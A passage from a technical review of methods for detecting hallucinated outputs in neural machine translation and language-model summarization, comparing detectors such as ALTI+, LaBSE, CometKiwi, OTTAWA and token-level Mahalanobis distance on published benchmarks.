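| 0, 0, 0.05, 0.95 | 0, 0, 0.05, 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.55 = 0.95 |
| 0.95, 0.05, 0, 0 | 0.95, 1, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 + 0.70 + 0.40 = 1.95 |

Wass-to-Unif gives both patterns the same score. The second pattern is farther from the good translation because its attention is at the wrong end of the sentence.

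Wass-to-Data resembles the nearest-neighbour scores for unfamiliar text, but it measures distance from the model's good outputs, not from its training text. It also compares only attention, so a sentence on a new subject gets a low score if the decoder attends to it in the usual way. The quality of the stored translations mattered little. The AUROC was 0.833 with translations of any quality and 0.842 with only the best-rated ones.

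Matching by length mattered more, and without it the AUROC was 0.807. An oscillatory hallucination is often too long for its source, so a good translation of the same length tends to have a longer source and attention that covers more positions.

The combined detector, Wass-Combo, first computes the Wass-to-Unif score, which is very fast. If that score is higher than the scores of 99.9% of held-out translations, Wass-Combo rescales it to match Wass-to-Data scores and uses it as the warning score. Otherwise, it computes the Wass-to-Data score and uses that.

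### Source contribution and sentence similarity

A token can receive a lot of attention from the decoder and still have little effect on the output. ALTI+ estimates that effect by splitting the calculation in each layer into contributions from individual tokens and tracking these through the network. This gives an estimate of how much of each output token comes from the source and how much from the words already written. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, average the source's contribution over the output and treat a low value as a sign of possible hallucination.

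They also tested LASER and LaBSE, which they used to measure similarity between the source and the translation, on the same German–English benchmark. The table combines results by type from the optimal transport study, which also tested ALTI+. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 90% of the hallucinations.

| Detector | All | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
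|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.834 (59%) | 0.956 (5%) | 0.802 (65%) | 0.711 (73%) |
| ALTI+ | 0.843 (66%) | 0.982 (2%) | 0.738 (89%) | 0.714 (77%) |
| Wass-to-Unif | 0.804 (72%) | 0.964 (3%) | 0.722 (88%) | 0.698 (79%) |
| Wass-to-Data | 0.842 (48%) | 0.882 (37%) | 0.776 (64%) | 0.878 (40%) |
| Wass-Combo | 0.872 (48%) | 0.966 (4%) | 0.789 (65%) | 0.857 (41%) |
| CometKiwi | 0.870 (35%) | 0.878 (34%) | 0.818 (43%) | 0.930 (24%) |
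| LaBSE | 0.917 (27%) | 0.989 (1%) | 0.897 (29%) | 0.846 (50%) |

Most detectors find fully detached hallucinations easily. Dale and colleagues report that when each detector's threshold is set to catch 90% of them, 67% of ALTI+'s flags are correct, compared with 31% for log-probability. But ALTI+ has the highest false positive rate of the detectors on strongly detached hallucinations, probably in part because it averages the source's contribution across all the words in a translation. If the source contributes 60% to each of seven accurate words and 30% to each of three invented ones, the average is still 51%.

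LaBSE is the best detector overall but has trouble detecting oscillatory hallucinations, perhaps because a repeated phrase barely changes the sentence vector. LASER did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.794 for all hallucinations and 0.912 for fully detached ones. Dale and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how the two encoders were trained. An entailment model that checked whether the source and translation imply each other came close to LaBSE, with an AUROC of 0.909.

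CometKiwi detected hallucinations far better than COMET-QE, whose AUROC was only 0.702. CometKiwi's training data included many hallucinations, so COMET-QE's poor result seems to come from its training data rather than from quality estimation itself.

For CometKiwi's false positive rate on all hallucinations, the table uses the 35% reported by Himmi, Staerman and colleagues (2024) in *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation*. The optimal transport study reports 54% for the same detector and data, but that does not fit its own results by type, since a threshold that catches 90% of every type needs a rate of only about 43%. With the 35% figure, Wass-Combo no longer has a lower false positive rate than CometKiwi, contrary to the optimal transport study's conclusion. The two detectors have about the same AUROC.

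Wass-Combo also misses translations that simply copy the German source, because the attention still moves through the sentence normally. A developer can catch these by comparing the output with the source.

### Other languages and another model

All these results come from one model and one language pair. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) tested whether the findings hold more widely. They used a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's 200-language translation model, and had professional translators label its output in 18 directions. Ten directions pair English with a language that has plenty of training data, such as German or Chinese. Six pair English with Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba, and two connect Spanish and Yoruba, for which the model had no direct training pairs.

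HalOmi grades hallucinations by how many words they affect, so its version of AUROC measures how often a detector correctly orders two translations with different grades. The averages in the table come from *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024). The table also includes OTTAWA itself, a later detector.

| Detector | Ample training data | Little training data | Spanish–Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
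| Log-probability | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| ALTI+ | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Wass-Combo | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| LaBSE | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| BLASER 2.0-QE | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| OTTAWA | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The earlier ranking does not hold on HalOmi. Wass-Combo was the best detector on the German–English benchmark among those that use only the translator, but it performs close to chance on HalOmi. The language pair cannot be the whole explanation, because Wass-Combo reached only 0.65 on HalOmi's own German–English translations. NLLB normally gives about 75% of its attention to the end-of-sentence marker, so attention concentrated on one token is not a warning sign in this model. Removing the marker from the calculation did not help much. A programming error is unlikely, because Dale and colleagues had nearly reproduced the original results on the original data.

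Log-probability and LaBSE still work well for languages with plentiful training data, but much less well for rarer ones. Dale and colleagues conclude that detectors based on the translator itself work best for the rarer languages, but in their results BLASER 2.0-QE, a separate model, does much better on these languages than log-probability and ALTI+. A separate model can therefore do well if its training covers the language, as BLASER's does.

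The results for single directions are less certain than the averages because each direction has only 144 to 197 translations. In some directions, as few as 3% of the translations contain a hallucination.

Dale and colleagues also used HalOmi to test artificial hallucinations, which researchers often use because natural ones are rare. They weakened the connection between NLLB's encoder and decoder until the model hallucinated more. ALTI+ scored higher than log-probability on these translations (0.83 to 0.72) but lower on the natural ones (0.74 to 0.79). A developer who compares detectors on artificial hallucinations can therefore choose one that does worse on natural ones.

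The examples from HalOmi suggest that distance from training data could catch some hallucinated translations but also flag correct ones. Dale and colleagues found that many severe errors came from inputs unlike the training data, such as dates, fragments and sentences with typing errors. NLLB turned one date and time into a Spanish sentence about a bill on social security. An input distance might well flag that input, but it might also flag "Kemet.", a one-word input that the model correctly copied into Spanish. Log-probability raised a false alarm on the "Kemet." translation. LaBSE gave that translation a perfect similarity of 1.00 and the invented sentence about social security 0.09.

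### Aligning the words

OTTAWA looks for output words that have no counterpart in the source. It embeds every word with LaBSE, then measures the cosine distance between each source word and each output word. It also adds an artificial "null" word to the source and usually sets that word's distance from every output word to the median of all these distances.

The program then matches the output words to source words or the null word so that the total distance is as small as possible. Each output word has an equal share of mass, all of which must be assigned. A real source word can receive only a limited amount, while the null word can receive all of it. An output word that is farther than the median from all source words therefore tends to be matched to the null word, and many such matches indicate a hallucination. Running the same procedure from source to output finds omissions.

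Ordinary alignment programs are built on the assumption that the translation is correct, so they match "cat" with "dog" if nothing better is available. OTTAWA averaged 0.79 on HalOmi's hallucinations, while the best of the other alignment methods averaged 0.72 with the same embeddings. BLASER 2.0-QE scored higher on hallucinations, at 0.83, but lower than OTTAWA on omissions.

These figures may understate OTTAWA's usefulness to an editor, because its two scores usually show whether a translation has added or dropped material, whereas LaBSE gives a low similarity in both cases. OTTAWA can also mark the suspicious words, although ALTI+ was better at this, with an AUROC of 0.78 for single hallucinated words compared with OTTAWA's 0.70.

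### Hallucinations on unfamiliar text

On the German–English benchmark, log-probability did well on in-domain text. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, collected hallucinations from models translating text outside their domain. They gave EU legislation to a German–English model and TED talks to an English–Chinese one, both trained on data from the WMT news contests. Annotators found 189 detached hallucinations among 423 German–English translations and 111 among 408 English–Chinese ones. The researchers had again picked mostly suspicious translations, so these shares are far higher than in normal output.

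Xu and colleagues' own detector traces each output word back through the network to the source tokens that influenced it. These tokens change as the model moves through a good translation, but when it hallucinates, it tends to rely on the same few from start to finish. A classifier with fewer than 400 parameters uses these patterns to detect hallucinations. Xu and colleagues trained it on hallucinations they had provoked with misspellings, odd capital letters and inserted words.

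| Detector | German–English, legislation | English–Chinese, talks |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.377 | 0.498 |
| COMET-QE | 0.824 | 0.894 |
| LASER | 0.895 | 0.753 |
| XLM-R classifier | 0.456 | 0.933 |
| Source influence, from attention | 0.701 | 0.686 |
| Source influence, traced through the network | 0.914 | 0.965 |

The probability a model assigns to its translation detects hallucinations no better than guessing on the talks and worse than guessing on the legislation. Xu and colleagues found that this probability could be low for faithful translations with rare words and high for hallucinations made of common ones. This fits Wang and Sennrich's finding that a hallucination's probability drops little after its first words.

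Distance might not fill this gap. All 423 sources in the German–English test are EU legislation, so to score well, a distance would have to rank the hallucinated translations above the others within one unfamiliar domain. Input distance predicted quality only weakly within such domains in the data of Ren and colleagues. Distance could still show that legislation is unfamiliar to a model trained to translate news, and a developer might then stop trusting the model's probabilities.

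A separate detector can also do poorly on unfamiliar text. Xu and colleagues trained the XLM-R classifier on artificial examples from the translators' training data. It did very well on the talks but worse than chance on the legislation.

Studies also disagree about how much the source contributes to hallucinated translations. Dale and colleagues treat a low overall contribution as the warning sign, while Xu and colleagues found a slightly higher contribution in the hallucinations they had provoked. The two teams measured the contribution differently, and provoked hallucinations may not behave like natural ones. The distribution of the source's contribution, and whether it changes, may be a more reliable sign than the contribution's size.

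### Combining detectors

Since LaBSE misses many oscillatory hallucinations that CometKiwi catches, combining the two should help. Himmi and colleagues do this with a method called STARE, which needs no labelled hallucinations. For each detector *k* with score $s_k$, it finds the lowest and highest scores in a reference set of translations and computes a weight

$$w_k = \frac{s_k-\min s_k}{\max s_k-\min s_k}$$

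The combined score is the sum of $w_k s_k$ over all detectors, where $s_k$ is a detector's raw score and the weight $w_k$ is larger when that score is close to the top of the detector's usual range. About 1,000 reference translations are enough to estimate that range. Because the formula still uses raw scores, a detector that scores on a larger scale could dominate the sum.

On the German–English benchmark, STARE had an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.917 for LaBSE, and cut the false positive rate from 27% to 17%. A combination of only four detectors reduced it to 14%, although Himmi and colleagues picked that combination after seeing the results.

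The gain is smaller on HalOmi, where the evaluation used only the ten translation directions with ample training data. STARE's AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.888 for LaBSE. Its false positive rate was 29%, lower than LaBSE's 35% but the same as that of log-probability alone. A developer working with these languages may therefore see little reduction in false alarms from running seven detectors instead of log-probability alone.

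Requiring two detectors to agree is a simpler option when avoiding false alarms is important. Xu and colleagues tried this on 10,000 English news sentences, without selecting suspicious ones first. They set each detector to flag 1% of the translations. Their source-influence detector and LASER agreed on nine translations, eight of which were hallucinations. Of the 20 translations that the source-influence detector alone ranked as most suspicious, only nine were hallucinations. Nobody checked the remaining thousands of translations, so the number of missed hallucinations is unknown.

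### Recent uses, and language models as detectors

Developers also use detectors to prevent hallucinations. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025), the model to be improved translates large collections of text, and BLASER 2.0-QE scores the results. Translations above a chosen hallucination score become examples of what the model should avoid in further training. The model can learn only from hallucinations that the detector recognizes, so the method would be limited on language pairs where BLASER is weak, such as Spanish–Yoruba.

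Large language models can also act as detectors. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) tests a range of open models by giving them a source sentence with two translations and asking which one contains a hallucination. It counts any translation that the source does not entail as a hallucination, a broader definition than full or strong detachment.

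This task is easier than the one a deployed detector faces. The model compares two translations and picks the bad one, so guessing would be right half the time. A deployed detector gets a single translation, which is almost always free of hallucinations. The success of language-model judges in the 2026 WMT contest doesn't show that they can reliably catch hallucinations either, because a contest between good systems contains few detached translations.

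### The missing test of Mahalanobis distance

The detector comparisons by Guerreiro, Dale, Xu, Himmi, Huang and their colleagues all leave out MD and RMD, so it is still unknown how well distance from the training data detects hallucinations on these benchmarks.

The closest substitute is an Isolation Forest, a baseline that Himmi and colleagues adapted from work on unfamiliar text. It splits data at random and treats a point as abnormal if a few splits separate it from the rest. They applied it to the scores of the other detectors, so it measures whether a translation has an unusual combination of scores. With 100,000 in-domain translations as the reference set, its AUROC on the German–English benchmark was 0.928, slightly above LaBSE's. On HalOmi, where the reference set was a small part of the benchmark, the AUROC fell to 0.763. This shows that distance from normal cases can work when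 the measurements are informative and normal examples are plentiful, but it leaves open whether the translator's average embeddings are informative enough.

Output RMD seems more promising than input RMD. It might detect oscillatory hallucinations, since averaging over a few repeated words probably gives a different result from averaging over a normal sentence. Fluent detached hallucinations are probably harder to detect, because many consist of phrases common in the training data.

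Researchers could test what output distance adds without collecting new labels, because the German–English benchmark, its model and its training data are public. They could also use dropout to produce a correct translation of each sentence the model hallucinated on, then compare the two outputs. Both outputs would have the same source, so the comparison would separate the effect of output distance from that of the source.

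## Do distance scores work for large language models that translate and summarize?

Output distance is harder to test on general-purpose language models because they learn from huge collections of text that their developers often keep secret. To compute a Mahalanobis distance (MD) for such a model, a developer has to choose which vectors to use and what to measure their distance from.

### Choosing the vectors and the reference set

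Most large language models are decoder-only. One stack of layers processes the prompt and generates the answer, so there is no separate encoder to supply an input embedding. A developer could average the vectors of the prompt's tokens, but that average would also reflect the instructions and any worked examples in the prompt, not just the text to translate. In their benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues average the last-layer vectors of the generated tokens to get an output embedding. A system that relies on this embedding can't reject a text until it has generated an output.

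Choosing the reference set is harder. The BBC summarizer had a definite training collection, and "in-domain" meant text like the articles in it. A general-purpose model is trained on news, contracts, forum posts and much else, so it is less clear what counts as in-domain. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, add that the pre-training data would be a doubtful reference even if it were public, because a model may do badly on some of the tasks it covers. For example, a model trained on many contracts may still summarize them badly.

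Researchers therefore usually take the reference set from the task. Vashurin and colleagues use 1,000 examples from the training part of each dataset, such as the BBC articles of XSum, whether or not the language model was trained on them. The distance then measures how unusual an output is for the task rather than how far it is from what the model has learned. The test texts come from the same dataset as the reference examples, so they are all in-domain in this sense. This removes the differences between collections that explained much of the earlier success of relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD).

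A few open models have public training data. Hofmann and colleagues tested attention pooling on one of them, Pythia-160M, but with only 160 million parameters it is too small to be useful for translation or summarization.

### A language the model had not learned

German is a fairly clear example of unfamiliar input for BLOOMZ, a multilingual model that follows instructions, because its developers did not specifically train it on German. Darrin and colleagues asked BLOOMZ to translate short sentences into English and tested whether each score could separate the German sentences from those in languages the model had learned.

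| Score | AUROC on BLOOMZ | AUROC on small translators, related languages |
|---|---|---|
| RainProof, in-domain examples | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| MD | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| RainProof, uniform distribution | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Every score did worse on BLOOMZ than on the small translators, even though those tests involved distinguishing pairs as close as Catalan and Spanish. One possible reason is that the familiar sentences came from several languages. Their embeddings may form a cluster for each language, which a single Gaussian fits poorly. RainProof's second version compares an output with the closest single example, so clusters should affect it less, and it was the best score here. Another possible reason is that BLOOMZ learned some German from web pages mostly in other languages.

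The BLOOMZ test covers one unseen language and leaves out RMD. It also doesn't measure translation quality, so we don't know whether withholding the flagged sentences would have helped. Darrin and colleagues point out that language models learn about 100 of the world's 7,000 languages, so unknown languages are a real problem. But a developer who worries only about them could run a language identification program instead.

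### Sequence-level distance in the benchmarks

Vashurin and colleagues tested whether scores predict quality. They compared 28 scores on two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, which had no training in following instructions. To summarize a quality-abstention curve in one number, they use the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). With *A* for the area under the curve,

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

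The ideal order withholds the worst outputs first. If the area is 0.60 for random withholding, 0.80 for the ideal order and 0.65 for the order based on a score, the PRR is 0.25. A PRR of 0 means the score is no better than chance, and a negative PRR means it tends to withhold the better outputs.

The table gives PRR, with COMET measuring translation quality and AlignScore measuring summary quality. AlignScore is a trained model that estimates whether one text supports another, and here it compares the output with the reference.

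| Score | XSum: Stable LM | XSum: Mistral | French–English: Stable LM | French–English: Mistral | German–English: Stable LM | German–English: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output MD | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Output RMD | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Robust density estimation | −0.59 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.09 | 0.04 | −0.16 |
| Perplexity | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
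| Hybrid of MD and probability | −0.29 | −0.35 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| SAR | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

SAR (Shifting Attention to Relevance) samples several outputs, gives more weight to the words that matter most for the meaning, and lowers the warning score when the samples agree.

For translation, withholding outputs by distance works about as well as withholding them at random, while perplexity works well. The hybrid performs almost exactly like perplexity alone, so MD adds almost nothing. This is consistent with Ren and colleagues' earlier finding that adding distance to perplexity helped only when comparing collections of sentences, because each test here contains a single collection. On XSum, RMD does better than perplexity only because perplexity is useless there.

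An earlier evaluation, *LM-Polygraph* (2023), gave a slightly better result for one translation task. With ROUGE-L, another measure of shared wording, RMD scored 0.17 on French–English, compared with 0.45 for the probability of the whole output. On XSum, however, RMD scored −0.10.

These figures may understate how well distance works, because 1,000 reference texts are very few for such large vectors. Mistral's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so a covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 of them has no variance in at least 3,097 directions. Such a matrix has no inverse, and the distances depend on the workaround the program uses. Hofmann and colleagues ran into the same limit with PEGASUS. The small sample is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because robust density estimation reduces the number of dimensions before it fits the Gaussian, and it did worse than plain MD in every column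 of the table.

Distance scores also did poorly in a later benchmark, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026), which compared 46 scores on four datasets with three models. MD and RMD were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model. The result bears only partly on summarization and translation, because none of the datasets involves translation and only one, RAGTruth, includes summaries, which it mixes with answers about a passage and descriptions of data.

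Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated response need not look unusual among a model's other responses, since the same model generated them all. They also acknowledge that their choice of layer, reference data and background may have made the distance scores perform worse.

RAGTruth was hard for most other scores too. For Llama 2 13B, response length was the best predictor of unsupported statements, with an AUROC of 0.75. Annotators found unsupported statements in 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85% of the longest fifth. Averaging the token vectors removes most information about length, which may be another reason MD and RMD performed poorly on this dataset.

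### Measuring distance from good outputs

Vazhentsev and colleagues, whose first author also led the earlier tests on mBART, changed both the vectors and the reference set. Their unit is the token, and their reference set consists of responses that turned out well:

1. The developer runs the model on a set of prompts, 2,000 for each summarization dataset, and measures the quality of every response.
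2. Responses below a threshold drop out. For summaries, the threshold is an AlignScore of 0.3.
3. For each layer of the model, the developer fits a Gaussian to the vectors of all tokens in the remaining responses.
4. For a new response, the system computes the MD of every token at a given layer and averages the results.

If $h_{t,l}$ is the vector of output token *t* at layer *l*, and $\mu_l$ and $\Sigma_l$ are the mean and covariance of the tokens from good responses, the average token-level Mahalanobis distance (ATMD) is

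$$\mathrm{ATMD}_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(h_{t,l}-\mu_l)^\top\Sigma_l^{-1}(h_{t,l}-\mu_l)$$

The relative version, ATRMD, subtracts each token's distance to a second, background Gaussian. This Gaussian is fitted to all the tokens the model generates for prompts from another collection, whether the responses are good or bad.

MD averages the vectors first and then computes one distance, while ATMD computes the distances first. The order matters. Leaving out the layer, and writing $\bar h$ for the average token vector, the two are related by

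$$\mathrm{ATMD} = (\bar h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\bar h-\mu) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(h_t-\bar h)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h_t-\bar h)$$

The first term is the distance of the average. The second measures how widely the tokens scatter around that average, which MD ignores.

The two artificial texts from the discussion of attention pooling, which have the same average, show the effect. Hofmann and colleagues gave their tokens a random scatter with a standard deviation of 0.1. The familiar tokens, near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), therefore have a variance of 2.01 along the diagonal that joins them and only 0.01 across it. A token at (1, 1) has an MD of 2/2.01, or about 1, while a token of the unfamiliar text at (1, −1) has an MD of 2/0.01, or 200, so ATMD separates the two texts easily.

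Some of ATMD's advantage over MD could also come just from there being far more tokens than texts. Two thousand summaries contain tens of thousands of tokens, enough to estimate a covariance matrix with 4,096 dimensions.

The bigger change is that ATMD measures distance from outputs that scored well on a quality metric, rather than from training texts. The developer therefore needs labelled responses, and the labels can come from references, human raters or a larger language model. The original output MD already partly measured distance from good outputs, because its Gaussian described summaries written by people, which were presumably good.

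Vazhentsev and colleagues tested these scores with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets, three of which contain summaries (XSum, SAMSum and CNN/DailyMail). Sequence-level MD and RMD mostly had a PRR near or below zero, as in the earlier benchmark. Token-level distance was better on every dataset except SAMSum, where all the density scores performed similarly. It usually worked best with vectors from the middle layers. The scores were consistently worse without the step that selects good responses, and the largest losses, of 0.2 to 0.3 in PRR, occurred in question answering.

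### Training a regression on the distances

The best layer differs from task to task, so Vazhentsev and colleagues combine the layers with a regression. They split the labelled responses into two parts, fit the Gaussians on the first, and compute the score of each response in the second at every layer. They can then train the regression on responses that were not used to fit the Gaussians. Scores from different layers tend to rise and fall together, which makes a regression unstable, so the researchers first use principal component analysis to reduce each response's scores to ten numbers, then train a linear regression to predict quality from them. Finally, they refit the Gaussians on all the labelled responses.

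Two variants also use the model's own probability for the whole output. The first adds this probability as another input to the regression. The second, a hybrid, ranks a response by its probability alone if the regression's warning score is low, and otherwise by a weighted sum of its probability rank and its warning score rank. This follows the older idea that a model's confidence is more reliable on inputs similar to its training data.

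The table compares these methods by PRR, with AlignScore as the quality measure. SAPLMA, another trained predictor, is a small neural network that takes a middle layer's hidden vectors as input and computes no distances.

| Score | Llama: XSum | Llama: SAMSum | Llama: CNN/DailyMail | Gemma: XSum | Gemma: SAMSum | Gemma: CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | −0.108 | 0.308 | 0.242 | −0.191 | 0.298 | 0.010 |
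| Semantic entropy | 0.012 | 0.206 | 0.096 | 0.070 | 0.261 | 0.128 |
| SAR | 0.044 | 0.217 | 0.154 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.117 |
| SAPLMA | 0.129 | 0.313 | 0.179 | 0.194 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| Regression on ATRMD | 0.181 | 0.282 | −0.004 | 0.239 | 0.282 | 0.063 |
| Regression on ATRMD and probability | 0.179 | 0.408 | 0.016 | 0.273 | 0.362 | 0.058 |
| Hybrid | 0.187 | 0.297 | 0.048 | 0.253 | 0.317 | 0.063 |

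On XSum, the distance-based methods beat all the others with both models. On CNN/DailyMail they fail, and with Llama, perplexity is far ahead. The results on SAMSum fall in between. Adding the probability helps there, and with Gemma, SAPLMA is slightly better than any of the distance methods.

The XSum result is larger with ROUGE-L. The regression on ATRMD scores 0.389 with Llama and 0.444 with Gemma, while perplexity scores −0.384 and −0.361, so the summaries the models were most confident about were among the worst by this measure. Style may be part of the reason. A model may be very confident when it copies the article's opening, but the resulting summary may share few words with XSum's one-sentence reference. If so, the regression may have learned to recognize the BBC's style of summary as much as good summaries in general.

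The comparison is also less fair than it seems, because the figures for perplexity are strongly negative. A score that reliably points the wrong way is still informative, and a few labelled examples would be enough to reverse it. Only the regression had such examples. A regression on probability alone, trained with the same labels, would have shown how much the distances contribute, but none was included.

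Once trained, the method takes little computation. The hybrid added 5% to the normal running time and the regression with probability added 8%, whereas methods that sample five more outputs, such as SAR and semantic entropy, added 350% or more. The main burden is labelling responses for training. For most of the datasets, 200 to 500 labelled responses gave results only slightly below those with the full training set, but SAMSum needed more.

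### Changing the task

A regression trained on labelled summaries could fail on a different kind of text, just as quality estimators do. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested this by training on 400 examples from each dataset except one, then testing on the one left out. They report this test for only one summarization dataset, SAMSum. The table gives PRR with AlignScore for Llama.

| Score | Trained on SAMSum | Trained on the other datasets |
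|---|---|---|
| Regression on ATRMD and probability | 0.408 | 0.314 |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 0.229 |
| SAPLMA | 0.313 | 0.075 |

The distance-based methods keep about three quarters of their PRR, while SAPLMA loses most of its own. Distances may transfer better because they reduce each layer to one number, whereas a network that takes thousands of coordinates as input can rely on features specific to its training tasks.

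This is a fairly mild test because the training data still included news summaries from XSum and CNN/DailyMail. The result is also less impressive when compared with scores that need no training. Perplexity has a PRR of 0.308 on SAMSum, about the same as the transferred regression. With ROUGE-L as the quality measure, the transferred regression falls to 0.207 and the hybrid to 0.413, while the probability of the whole output beats both with 0.452. A developer without labels for dialogue summarization would have little reason to prefer the distance methods.

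### Distance or a trained predictor?

One interpretation of these results is that distance works for large language models when it is computed per token and used in a regression trained on labels. The transfer test supports this, since the regression on distances held up much better than a network that used the vectors directly. The benefit of the background on XSum supports it too. With AlignScore, the regression on ATMD reached 0.062 with Llama and 0.048 with Gemma, while the version with ATRMD reached 0.181 and 0.239. Both versions used the same labels, so labels alone cannot explain the gap.

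The other interpretation is that little of the original idea remains, and the successful method is a quality predictor that happens to use distances as inputs. The main evidence is the unsupervised scores. When the Gaussian describes ordinary texts from the task, as in the work of Vashurin and colleagues, MD and RMD predict almost nothing about quality. The scores improve when the Gaussian describes good outputs, and improve again when a regression learns from quality labels. On SAMSum and CNN/DailyMail, with both models, SAPLMA, which uses no distances, matches or beats the regression that uses only ATRMD. The predictor that Fathullah and colleagues trained on T5's encoder vectors also fits this interpretation.

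*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) takes this development further in question answering. It describes a method that computes two Mahalanobis distances for each token, one to tokens from correct answers and one to tokens from incorrect answers. The method then trains a calibrator on both distances and the model's confidence. The distances therefore help predict whether an answer is correct, without reference to the training data.

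The second interpretation fits the evidence on summaries better. Distances can be useful inputs, as the first interpretation holds, but their appeal was the claim that a developer could use them to predict bad output from training texts alone, without quality labels. No result on large language models supports that claim so far.

The evidence has two large gaps. None of the eleven datasets that Vazhentsev and colleagues used involves translation, so nobody knows whether ATMD or ATRMD would add anything to perplexity, which already works well for translation. The quality tests also draw their texts from one dataset at a time, whereas Ren and colleagues got their best results on a mixture. A fair test would give a large model a similar mixture and fit the Gaussian to only one of its sources.

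The models in the quality tests are also small by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters, and all date from 2023 or 2024. Larger models may have fewer gaps for distance scores to detect. If a company offers a model only through an interface, only that company could compute these distances.
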